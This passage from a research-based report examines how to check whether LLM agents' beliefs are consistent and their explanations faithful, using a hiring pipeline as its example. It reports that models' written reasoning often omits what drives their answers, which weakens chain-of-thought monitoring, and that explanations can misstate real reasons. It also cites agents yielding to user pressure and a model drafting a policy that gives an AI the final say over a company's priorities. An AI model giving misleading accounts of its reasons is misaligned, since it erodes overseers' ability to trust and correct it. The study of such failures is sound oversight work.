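Consistency rises sharply partly because the procedure removes the conflicts that the score counts. The rise in accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85 is therefore better evidence that the procedure corrects mistakes. The share of "unknown" answers hardly changed, so the procedure did not succeed by avoiding questions. The exact gains are uncertain, however, because a second table in the paper starts DeepSeek-R1 at 0.62 for consistency and 0.68 for accuracy, and the paper doesn't explain why these figures differ from those in the first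 table. The paper also reserves only a tenth of the case files for testing, so the results are probably based on about 39 files.

Most of the improvement comes from the solver check itself, which raised the share of consistent sets from 0.52 to 0.84, averaged over five models. Letting the model retry raised it to 0.88, and showing the model which commitments conflicted raised it to 0.91. The set of conflicting commitments is probably valuable to a reviewer beyond this last gain of 0.03, because it is also the explanation that a recruiter needs.

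### Mistakes in translation

Two people checked a sample of the extracted commitments and found that about 7% were wrong. The paper's text and table describe this sample differently. The text reports 8 failures in 100 cases, 25 from each of four domains, while the table reports 12 failures in 160 cases, 40 from each domain. Both versions give an error rate of 7% to 8%, but the chance of an error grows with the number of claims in a file. If each claim has a 7% chance of being translated wrongly and the errors are independent, a file with five claims has a 30% chance of containing at least one error.

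Some mistranslations can hide a contradiction, although Salla and colleagues report that all the failures they found led to a harmless "unknown". If the extractor turns "three years" into "at least three years", the formula is still valid and compatible with the scorer's claim, so the solver passes the file.

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) separates the translation into logic, the solver's verdict, and the translation of the verdict back into words, all of which have to be right. A program can verify the verdict, but that check does not cover either translation. In the hiring example, the solver finds only that two claims conflict under the rule, so a reviewer that reports "the applicant lacks the required experience" goes beyond the result. It is safer to show the recruiter the original claims next to the formulas.

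The fixed-format claims that Bańka and Chudziak propose would avoid much of the work of translating prose into formulas, because a field containing "payroll years: 3" can go straight into a formula.

### Checking beliefs while agents work

Before agents became common, researchers were already trying to make language models' assertions consistent with one another. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) cites two early examples. BeliefBank (2021) added a memory to a language model to make its beliefs more systematic. Mitchell and colleagues (2022) used natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. Newer systems apply the same idea to agents before they act.

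*Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) tested the use of a solver to check agents' beliefs in a simulated city. Three agents delivered food, medicine and security to districts whose health fell when supplies ran low. Before acting, each agent wrote private beliefs about the state of the simulation, which the system translated into formulas for a solver called Clingo. When the beliefs conflicted, the system searched for a minimal set of conflicting beliefs, and a language model explained the conflict in plain words. The agent then had up to three attempts to write consistent beliefs.

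The results varied by model. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept the districts healthier when it had both the checked beliefs and a prompt to predict what the other agents would do. GPT-4o did well with or without these additions. Llama 3.1 8B did best with the predictions alone and got worse when the checked beliefs were added. Kostka and Chudziak suspect that the additions overloaded weaker models, and note that vague wording limited what the solver could do.

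These models are old, and the experiment does not isolate the solver's effect, because agents had either written beliefs with a solver check or neither. The main measure was the districts' final health, which depends on much more than consistency. A separate reviewer might avoid overload, since the worker would not have to maintain and correct a second set of statements while doing its job.

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test by checking whether each conclusion follows from the reasons given for it. The model must split every reasoning step into the facts it uses, any background assumptions, and a conclusion. The solver then checks whether the conclusion could be false while the facts and assumptions are true. If it couldn't, the conclusion follows. If a step scores too low, the model gets feedback and rewrites its reasoning from that point.

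This test could expose faults that a search for contradictions would miss. Suppose the scorer writes, "She has a two-year career gap, so her payroll knowledge is out of date." This may not conflict with anything in the file, but the conclusion follows only if the scorer adds an assumption, for example that payroll knowledge goes out of date within two years. Once the test exposes that assumption, a recruiter can decide whether it is acceptable.

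Hu and colleagues tested LogicTrack with seven models on eight benchmarks, and it did better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning in 133 of 168 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ProofWriter benchmark rose from 54.27% to 79.90%. But with Llama 3.1 8B on QASC, a question-answering benchmark, accuracy fell from 84.93% to 75.34% even though the share of unverified steps also fell, from 44.65% to 16.30%. Reasoning can pass more checks and still lead to more wrong answers because a valid argument from a false assumption can have a false conclusion.

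LogicTrack therefore also checks whether the assumptions are grounded in the given facts or are acceptable common sense. In a test on tax-law questions, this grounding check alone raised Llama's accuracy by 11.0 percentage points, and the solver alone raised it by 9.6. For GPT-4o-mini, the grounding check added 10.7 points and the solver 12.9. Checking claims against the source helped about as much as checking the logic, so a reviewer of hiring decisions should do both.

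The framework in *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) also repairs an agent's beliefs before the agent acts on them or stores them in memory. It audits a belief, edits only the part that fails, and repeats the audit until the belief passes.

### Contradictions that never reach the reviewer

None of these methods can compare a claim that an agent has left out of its report. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents leave claims out. They planted 73 conflicts in the documents for 11 legal review tasks by changing a figure in some places but not others. Three models then looked for problems, either as a single agent or as a lead agent with workers. In one arrangement, the workers had to divide up the documents, and the lead could see only their reports.

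When the work was divided, the agents read more of the conflicting figures but reported fewer of the conflicts. Together, the workers read both figures in 68.7% of cases, compared with 50.2% for a single agent. The final report identified 13.2% of the conflicts, compared with 16.2% for the single agent. The main loss came when the workers reported to the lead, because they passed on both figures for only 35.2% of the pairs they had read. A worker that sees one ordinary-looking revenue figure has no reason to mention it if the conflicting figure is in another worker's documents.

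Even when both figures reached the lead, it often missed the conflict. It flagged 52 of 72 conflicts when one worker had supplied both figures, but only 6 of 35 when they came from different workers. The samples are small and cover only planted numerical conflicts, but the results suggest that a reviewer should extract claims from the full trace and use a program to compare them, rather than rely on spotting mismatches in the agents' summaries.

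The best arrangement, which let the lead agent read documents itself and decide whether to use workers, found only 24.2% of the conflicts. If the company in the hiring example uses one agent for résumés and another for cover letters, both should store every date and job title they find, even those that seem unimportant. The reviewer should also have access to the original documents.

### When beliefs are probabilities

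Probabilities can contradict each other even when no two sentences do. For example, an agent might give a 0.6 probability that the applicant would leave within a year and, in answer to a separate question, a 0.5 probability that she would stay. Exactly one of these will happen, so the two numbers should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1.

If the agent treats its probabilities as fair prices for bets, it will accept a sure loss. It will pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1.00 if she leaves and 0.50 for a ticket that returns 1.00 if she stays. The pair costs 1.10 and returns 1.00 either way, so the agent loses 0.10. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that each bet is fair by the agent's own probabilities, and only the combination ensures a loss.

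The inconsistency can change the company's decision even though the company is not betting. Suppose it invites only people who have at least a 0.5 chance of staying. The applicant passes if the company asks the agent how likely she is to stay, but fails if it asks how likely she is to leave and subtracts the answer from 1, which gives 0.4.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that it fits some probability distribution, exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Andrews and Sarkar use this theorem to measure how incoherent a model is. Their measure is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee for each unit staked:

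profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the stake on that event, which is negative for a bet against it. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The inner minimum is the profit in the worst outcome, and the outer maximum finds the bets that make this profit as large as possible. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can calculate the result.

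In the example, the bettor would sell the agent half of each ticket for a total of 0.55 and pay out 0.50, for a guaranteed profit of 0.05. This profit equals the distance from the agent's stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, 0.55 for leaving and 0.45 for staying, since each stated number has to change by 0.05. The reviewer can therefore report how large the contradiction is.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) gives a formula for repairing such a pair. If a is the stated probability of a claim and b that of its negation, the corrected probability of the claim is

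p = √(a(1 − b)) / [√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, this also gives about 0.55. The repaired numbers are consistent, but they contain no new information about whether the applicant would leave.

### How coherent are models' probabilities?

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about next-day stock returns for 100 combinations of stock and date. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked 14 related questions, each in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, though the models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence. Newer and stronger models were not necessarily more coherent, as the older GPT-OSS-120B did better than both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

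Small changes to the request greatly affected how coherent the probabilities were. For GPT-OSS-120B, naming the company, adding a news headline or including irrelevant remarks, such as one about having had coffee that morning, made them less coherent. Asking all 14 questions at once almost eliminated the incoherence.

Because of this last result, a reviewer testing whether an agent's separate answers are reliable should ask each question in a separate session. An agent given all the questions at once can make its probabilities add up without having any more information about the applicant. If the company instead wants consistent probabilities, it should ask for them together.

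In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether models obey the basic rules of probability. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not. They compared Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, with the language model Qwen3.8-27B. They took Qwen's probabilities both from the likelihood it gave to "yes" or "no" as the next word and from the numbers it wrote when asked.

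| System | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | "Yes" to both, of 480 pairs | "No" to both, of 480 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, next-word likelihood | 0.293 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 |

When Qwen's probabilities were taken from its next-word likelihoods, it rejected both a claim and its negation in 196 cases. When it wrote out its probabilities, it more often accepted both. The reviewer should therefore record how the pipeline obtained each probability, and the company should not mix the two methods. Li and colleagues tested only one ordinary language model, with its reasoning mode turned off. They cite another study in which GPT-5 passed this kind of test almost perfectly.

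A sum may differ slightly from 1 because of noise. When Li and colleagues asked Jev the same questions twice, its answers varied enough to explain an average gap from 1 of about 0.013. Jev's actual average gap was about five times as large, so most of it was not noise. Before flagging such gaps, a reviewer should repeat some questions to measure how much the agent's answers vary.

Checking claims in pairs can also miss errors that build up across several options. When Li and colleagues asked Jev about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. Likewise, the scorer's probabilities that an applicant is a strong, possible or weak match may not add up to 1 if the company asks about each in a separate question. Asking about all three in one multiple-choice question avoids this problem.

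### Whose error it is

A contradiction proves that at least one statement is false or that the translation into logic is wrong, but it does not show which. The error may also be in the source documents. If the résumé gives an end date of 2023 and the cover letter gives 2025, two agents can report their documents accurately and still contradict each other.

The reviewer should trace each claim back to its source and count independent sources rather than votes, because agents in a pipeline copy from one another. If the scorer and decider both repeat the reader's "six years", all three statements rest on one reading of the résumé.

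Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, use inconsistency as a reason to look for evidence. Their system prompts a model to explain a claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false. A second model measures how much the explanations contradict each other. If the first model is confident but its explanations conflict, the system searches for evidence on the disputed point. If the first model is also unsure, the system searches more deeply.

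With GPT-4o on a benchmark of complex claims, this method had an F1 score of 0.76 for identifying false claims, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for four other fact-checkers. (F1 combines the share of false claims found with the share of "false" verdicts that were right.) When the model is both confident and consistent, the system accepts its answer without looking anything up. Skipping the lookup saves time, but a hiring reviewer should not skip this step for facts that are easy to check in a résumé.

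The reviewer can also settle a conflict wrongly. *ExComm* (2026), a method for agents that work on a problem in parallel, sends a proposed resolution only to the agents whose beliefs conflicted, instead of simply overwriting those beliefs. If every agent adopts a wrong resolution, later checks are less likely to find the error because the agents all agree. For the same reason, the hiring company should keep the original claims in the trace after a correction.

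### Consistent and wrong

The most serious problem for a contradiction check is that agents can agree and still be wrong, as when they all rely on the same misreading of a résumé.

*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) describes this failure in a pipeline for handling technical incidents. If the first agent makes a plausible but wrong diagnosis, a later one produces a coherent plan for the wrong problem. The proposed remedy is a "reconciler" agent that reads all four earlier outputs together and looks for contradictions. But the other agents all received the first diagnosis, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is right. The reconciler also receives the original description of the incident, which gives it its best chance of catching the error. In hiring, the résumé has the same role. A reviewer without it may explain a corrupted belief fluently and never notice the error (see "How to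 stop the reviewer from justifying whatever it is shown").

The reviewer can add facts from the résumé to the premises, so that a misreading shows up as a contradiction. This works only if those facts come from a separate reading. If the reviewer copies them from the reader's output, it copies any misreading too.

Coherent probabilities can also be wrong or uninformative. Andrews and Sarkar point out that an agent can be perfectly coherent while being certain of a false outcome. In Li and colleagues' test, a model could have passed every check without looking at the items by always giving each label a probability of 1/3 and its negation 2/3. The company therefore has to test accuracy separately, by comparing forecasts with what later happened.

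### Disagreement and changes of mind

Agents can reasonably disagree when they have seen different evidence. Suppose one agent reads only the applicant's résumé and gives her a 0.7 chance of passing her probation, while another has also read a critical reference and gives her 0.4. Both estimates may be sensible. A bettor could profit by trading with both agents, even if each agent's own probabilities are coherent. The company should give both agents the same documents and ask again before it treats the disagreement as a fault.

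Attaching a source to each claim prevents many of these false alarms. "The résumé lists three years" and "the former employer reports six years" can both be true. The sources disagree about her experience, but neither agent has to withdraw its report.

An agent may also be right to change a stated belief. If the reader first finds three years of experience and then opens a second page that lists another job, it should revise the figure. A reviewer that adds every statement to one permanent belief state would flag this correction as a contradiction. The reviewer needs to record when each claim was current and remove a claim when the agent explicitly replaces it.

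But some changes of mind are mistakes. In one task from *KC-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle conflicting information, a database returned a valid contact number and an old one marked as not in use. Some models recognised that the old number had expired. A simulated user then insisted on using it without giving any new evidence, and models such as GPT-5.1 gave in and passed the expired number on for the system to use.

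The reviewer cannot tell from the two claims alone whether this reversal is a proper correction, so they have to check what happened between the claims. A new document, a corrected record or a tool result can justify a change. The reviewer should flag a reversal that follows only repetition by a recruiter who wants a particular candidate, because repetition does not justify a change.

Agents can also change an internal choice without contradicting themselves. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies this in a version of Twenty Questions, in which a model secretly chooses an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The model's choice can change to a different object while all its answers remain compatible with each other, so a check on stated beliefs would not detect the change.

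## How to test whether an explanation gives the real reasons

Suppose the decider rejects an applicant who has six years of payroll experience and a two-year career gap, with the note "other candidates had more experience". A decider that compared years of experience could have written this note, but so could one that rejects anyone with a gap, so a reader can't tell from the wording alone whether the note gives the real reason.

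*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that such rationales can still be useful, for example as a source of hypotheses. Having a second model read them does not solve the problem. *C2-Faith* (2026) took sound chains of reasoning and either replaced a step with one that did not follow or deleted some steps. Model judges were much worse at locating a bad step than at detecting that there was one, and they consistently overrated the completeness of reasoning with missing steps. Those faults were visible in the text, but an unstated cause may leave no sign there.

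A reviewer therefore has to compare the explanation with something else, either the trace or the worker agent's behaviour on other inputs.

### Trace each claim to the evidence

In the easiest test, which requires no rerun, the reviewer splits the explanation into factual claims and looks up each one in the trace. For the note above, it would check how many years of experience the invited candidates had. If half of them had five years or fewer, the note is misleading and the reviewer can flag it immediately. If they all had more than six, the claim is true, but it may still not be why the decider rejected her.

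He and Martens (2026) automated this kind of check in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. They trained a prediction program on five datasets, including credit applications and exam results, and used SHAP to score each feature's influence. A narrator agent described the four most important features in prose. An evaluator agent then extracted each feature's rank, direction and value from the prose, and a simple program compared them with the SHAP table. The narrator revised the text if anything differed. Some versions added a critic, which told the narrator how to correct each error, and a coherence agent, which suggested smoother wording.

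All versions began with the same 100 narratives, of which about 30 contained errors. The table shows how many still had errors after two revisions.

| Checking agents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 3 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 23 |
| Evaluator and critic | 9 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Evaluator, critic and coherence agent | 28 | 25 | 21 | 47 | 28 |

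Claude and GPT-5 could correct a narrative when told only which feature was wrong, while the other three models did much better with the critic's instructions. The coherence agent undid most of the improvement. It sometimes suggested grouping similar features, which changed their order of importance, or reversing a feature's effect to fit common sense. Narrators also reversed effects without being told to. In one case, the SHAP table showed that a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrative described it as a disadvantage. This is a serious fault in an explanation agent, because surprising reasons are often the ones a recruiter most needs to see.

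The drop from 30 faulty narratives to 3 probably overstates what a company would gain. He and Martens started from the worst of four batches by an older model, to leave room for improvement. The evaluator that guided the revisions also scored them, and the study did not check for errors the evaluator missed, although an earlier test of a similar evaluator found no missed errors.

More importantly, "faithful" in this study means that the prose matches the SHAP table, not that the table describes the prediction program correctly. The table also depends on which program SHAP is applied to. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) trained several models on 10,000 simulated credit scores produced by a known formula. All of them predicted the scores well, but their SHAP values differed and sometimes ranked the features in a different order. This doesn't prove that SHAP was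 wrong about any of the models, because they may have learned different rules. But a company therefore cannot explain its scorer by applying SHAP to a simpler model that gives similar ratings.

### Change a factor and run the case again

The next two tests use the explanation to make predictions. If the decider rejected the applicant for lack of experience, giving her more experience should change the result. If the career gap played no part, removing it should change nothing. The reviewer edits the résumé accordingly and runs each version several times, because a language model may not give the same answer twice. The results might look like this:

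| Version of the résumé | Invitations in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Six years, two-year gap (original) | 1 |
| Ten years, two-year gap | 2 |
| Six years, no gap | 9 |
| Ten years, no gap | 10 |

The factor the note names makes almost no difference, but the one it leaves out reverses the decision, so the reviewer should flag the note as unfaithful.

Other results are harder to interpret. Suppose each change on its own still led to a rejection, but both together led to an invitation. Either factor would then have been enough to reject her, and the note would be true but incomplete. A reviewer that tested only the named factor would wrongly conclude that experience was irrelevant, so the combination is worth testing before the reviewer accuses the decider of giving a false reason.

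The edits also need care, because filling the gap with two more years of payroll work would add experience too. Moving the job dates to close the gap is better because it keeps the total at six years, although it still changes when her career began.

In a pipeline, the reviewer also has to find out which agent used the factor. The decider may never have seen the gap. If the scorer took off points for it and the decider followed the ratings, the scorer is the source. Rerunning the decider with the original rating, and then with the rating for the résumé without the gap, would show whether the gap affected the decision through the scorer's rating.

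An explanation is easier to test when it points to specific words in the input. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a small guardrail that classifies a request as safe or unsafe and marks the words that justify the verdict. A tester can delete those words and see whether the verdict changes. This test is necessary even though one network produces both the verdict and the marks, because the network was trained to mark the words that GPT-4o-mini labelled as important, which may not be the words behind its own verdict.

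The main weakness of changing an unnamed factor is that somebody has to think of it first. If nobody suspects that the scorer prefers applicants from certain postcodes, nobody will change the postcode. ("How to test for discrimination with matched cases" covers sex, ethnicity and other protected traits.)

### Predict what the worker will do next

The fourth test is whether an explanation helps an outsider, either a person or another model, predict the worker's decisions. The outsider sees an applicant's résumé, the worker's decision on it and an altered résumé, and predicts the decision on the altered one, first without the explanation and then with it.

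Suppose the outsider predicts 70 of 100 altered résumés correctly without the explanation and 85 with it. The gain, which researchers call the simulatability gain, is 15 percentage points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

(0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5.

The explanations therefore gave half of the possible improvement. This normalised gain is 1 if the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they don't change accuracy, and negative if they reduce it.

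A gain of 15 points does not show that the explanations give the real reason. Applicants with career gaps tend to have fewer years of experience, so if the decider rejects people for gaps, an explanation that cites lack of experience will still predict many of its decisions. Only altered résumés that separate the two factors, such as one with long experience and a gap, would show which factor the decider uses.

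It also doesn't rule out that some explanations misled people. The explanations might have corrected 20 predictions and made 5 correct ones wrong, in which case the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about 6 to 24 points. The test can also miss the omission of a factor that rarely matters. If the gap decided only 3 of the 100 cases, leaving it out would lower the outsider's score by at most 3 points.

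The starting score of 70 needs checking too. If 70 of the altered résumés led to the same decision as the originals, the outsider could have reached that score by always predicting no change.

### How much do explanations help in practice?

Mayne and colleagues ran this test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an employee would soon leave a company or whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. The researchers matched each case with a real one from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which avoided the unrealistic cases that random edits can create. Five other models then predicted the answers to 7,000 such cases.

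Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with average gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Results also varied by dataset, from 6% of the possible improvement on moral dilemmas to 43% on a diabetes dataset, so a company should test explanations on its own task.

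Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even a perfect predictor could have achieved a normalised gain of only 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so this randomness explains only part of the shortfall from 100%.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. They interpret this as evidence that models have some information about their own workings that other models lack. But the unrelated models' explanations achieved about 90% of the same gain, so most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply, such as which features usually matter for heart disease. This is encouraging for a company that wants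 a separate explanation agent to write the reasons, but it makes a high score weak evidence of access to the worker's real reasons.

Explanations may help people less than they help models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered general-knowledge questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be chance. Model judges' accuracy rose by about 15 to 31 points on average, depending on the judge and the type of explanation.

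The choice of altered questions also mattered. People gained 6 points when the new question included extra background facts, but the change was between −2 and 1 points when a language model had written the new question freely. If recruiters will rely on the explanations, the company should test the explanations with recruiters, using altered résumés like those the recruiters will receive.

### Self-CTRL: training explanations to match behaviour

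Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, turn the prediction test into a training method. Applied to the scorer, it would work as follows:

1. The scorer states how it treats a class of cases, such as résumés with career gaps.
2. In a separate session, it rates one such résumé. It cannot see its stated rule while rating, or the rating while stating the rule.
3. A program or a model judge scores how well the rule fits the rating.
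4. Reinforcement learning makes the outputs with high scores more likely.

"Explanation training" changes only the stated rules, so that they describe what the model already does. "Behaviour training" changes only what the model does, so that it follows the stated rules. Mixed training changes both.

The first experiment used 100 named, imaginary coins, each with its own known bias. Llama-3.1-8B learned to produce sequences of heads and tails for all of them and to state the bias of 50. The researchers then applied explanation training to 40 of the other coins and kept 10 for testing. On those 10, the fit between the stated bias and the model's own flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64. (An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than giving the average for every coin.) A model that had been told the true biases of all 90 other coins reached 0.62, so explanation training did as well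 without being given the biases of the 40 coins it used.

The second experiment examined which requests the model refuses. Llama stated its rules for categories such as hate speech and privacy, and separately answered 756 requests. Eight copies of the model, each prompted with a different moral outlook, judged whether the answers followed the rules. The researchers expected a vague rule to divide the judges. They compared the results with the untrained model and with two baselines that rewarded good rules or good answers without checking one against the other.

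| Version | Normalised gain in prediction | Refused requests that its rule said it would refuse | Successful attacks on a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.09 | 36% | 15% |
| Explanation training | 0.81 | 92% | Below 15% |
| Mixed training | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behaviour training | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% |

The untrained model's rules slightly reduced an outside model's accuracy in predicting whether it would refuse or answer, from about 73% without the rules to about 71% with them. After explanation training, the rules raised accuracy to about 95%. Behaviour training made the model safer, but its rules stayed vague and did not help the outside model. The training also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 10%, a larger drawback than the paper's summary suggests. The baseline that rewarded only good answers did slightly better than behaviour training in the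 test of whether the model refused requests that met its stated rules for refusal.

After explanation training, some of the model's rules became accurate but unhelpful. When asked how it handled requests about human control over AI, the model gave the rule that it would not provide instructions for hacking credit card systems. It then wrote a policy giving an AI assistant the final say over a company's priorities. The rule fits this behaviour because it doesn't forbid such a policy, but it gives almost no information about how the model handles the topic. Similarly, the explanation from a scorer trained this way might include that it never rejects applicants for their handwriting but leave out how it treats career gaps.

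In early attempts, the model also tended to say "be safe" for every category, which is consistent with almost any behaviour. The researchers had to ask for specific conditions and add the varied judges to prevent this. The method did little to improve prediction for Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly everything, so the training data contained few refusals for its rules to explain. A company would similarly need applicants on both sides of every rule, including some the scorer penalises for a gap and some it does not.

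Pres and colleagues did not test the method against deliberately deceptive inputs, and they expect it to miss rare behaviour. The method also produces general rules rather than the reason for a particular decision, and it requires training the worker model. A company that rents its scorer from a vendor can still run the prediction test but cannot do the training.

### Does written reasoning show what drives the answer?

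The trace may include the reasoning that a model wrote before it answered. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring two qualities of this reasoning that a reader can judge directly. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it includes every step needed to reach the answer. Neither measure establishes that the reasoning is faithful.

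The usual test of faithfulness is to plant a hint that sways the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Turpin and colleagues used hidden cues to show that models leave out such influences, and Chen and colleagues later found the same problem in advanced reasoning models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that models in the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues revealed the hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 study by Young of 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. One common method, which rewards only correct answers, lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

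These rates are hard to compare because they depend on the hints, which text the researchers read, and how they decide whether it mentions a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) covers the last of these. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines differences between a model's reasoning and its final answer, and *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that the reasoning may be the more faithful of the two. The company should therefore store both if its vendor provides them.

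Hint tests are also becoming less useful. Mayne and colleagues point out that they work only if the hint sways the model, which happens less often as models improve. There is no agreed replacement. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) found that no leading developer reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each reported some tests but used different methods. Google DeepMind did not report such tests systematically in its safety framework reports.

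There is also a good argument that written reasoning is informative despite these failures. A language model can take only a limited number of internal steps before producing each word. For a long calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the text as a form of working memory. A simple hint may sway a model without it needing to write anything, so a hint test can make its reasoning look less useful than it would be on a hard task. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, argued in August 2025 that reasoning may be highly informative even when it counts as unfaithful.

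*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested whether models depend on their written reasoning by altering it partway through. On easy questions, the models ignored the changes and still reached the right answer, but on hard ones they followed the altered reasoning even when it was wrong. Across 28,584 continuations, how difficult the task was for the model accounted for nearly all of the variation the analysis could explain. The experiment shows that written reasoning affects the answer on hard tasks, but the reasoning may still omit other things that affect it.

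*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B needed its written reasoning to solve difficult medical cases, yet that reasoning almost never mentioned the patient's sex, which strongly influenced the diagnoses. This is one small model, but it shows that written reasoning can omit a cause of the answer even when the model needs that reasoning to solve the task.

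Rating a payroll clerk's résumé is probably easy for a current model, so the scorer's written reasoning may have little to do with its rating. The reviewer should still read the reasoning, because if the scorer writes that it took off ten points for a career gap, that is a good reason to investigate. Even if the reasoning never mentions the gap, the reviewer has to rerun the case without the gap to see whether the rating changes.

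### What access to the model's internals could add

Researchers can also study the numerical activity inside a model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), covers the main methods. The logit lens translates the activity at an intermediate stage into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Sparse autoencoders break the activity into simpler features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In activation patching, researchers copy activity from one run into another and check whether the output changes.

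Patching could show where in the scorer a career gap has its effect. A researcher would run the résumé with and without the gap, then copy part of the network's activity from the run without the gap into the run with it. If the rating rises, that part of the network carries the gap's influence. The researcher might also use sparse autoencoders to find factors that nobody had thought to change in the résumé. Those factors would still need testing, because a network can represent a fact without using it in the decision.

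These methods require access to the model's activity, which a company has if it runs an open-weight model itself but usually not if it rents one through a vendor. As of late 2026, there was little evidence that they could serve as a guardrail for a pipeline of agents. Even promising results can be fragile. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a probe (a small program trained to read information from a model's activity) appeared to be 99.9% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 75% when the researchers corrected the labels. To train a probe to detect when the scorer penalises career gaps, a company would first need to create labels by rerunning many résumés with and without the gap, since the scorer's own explanations would not be reliable labels.

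## How to stop the reviewer from justifying whatever it is shown

The reviewer's own explanations can be as misleading as a worker agent's. Suppose the reader misreads six years of payroll experience as four, and the decider rejects the applicant with the note "under five years". If the company asks the reviewer why the decider rejected her, the obvious answer is that she has four years and the job requires five. This answer is clear and matches the trace, but it repeats the reader's mistake.

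*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tests whether a reviewer justifies whatever it is shown, using an agent whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly.

### The electricity-grid experiment

The worker agent tracked electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation to match. It used active inference rather than a language model. In this method, an agent keeps an explicit estimate of the state of the world, updates it as readings arrive, and chooses actions that should keep the estimate accurate and lead to preferred outcomes. Here the estimate covered the level of demand, its trend and its volatility. A surprising reading moved the estimate only part of the way toward the new value, depending on how much weight the agent gave the reading relative to its earlier estimate. Because the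 program stored these quantities as numbers, the researchers could see how far a false reading had shifted the estimate.

The agent learned from data from 2015 to 2018 and then ran on 200 hours of later data. Its estimate of demand was normally off by about 403 MW, less than 1% of the grid's capacity.

Every hour, a language model had to explain the agent's action. It received the agent's previous belief, the observed demand, the updated belief, the forecast for the next hour, the gap between that forecast and the agent's own expectation, and the action ("increase", "decrease" or "hold"). In the prompt, Raval and colleagues described the model as an expert grid analyst and asked for one sentence on why the agent had chosen the action and what it meant for the grid. The prompt ended with "Focus on the practical grid implications, not the math." They used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and an unspecified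 version of Gemini.

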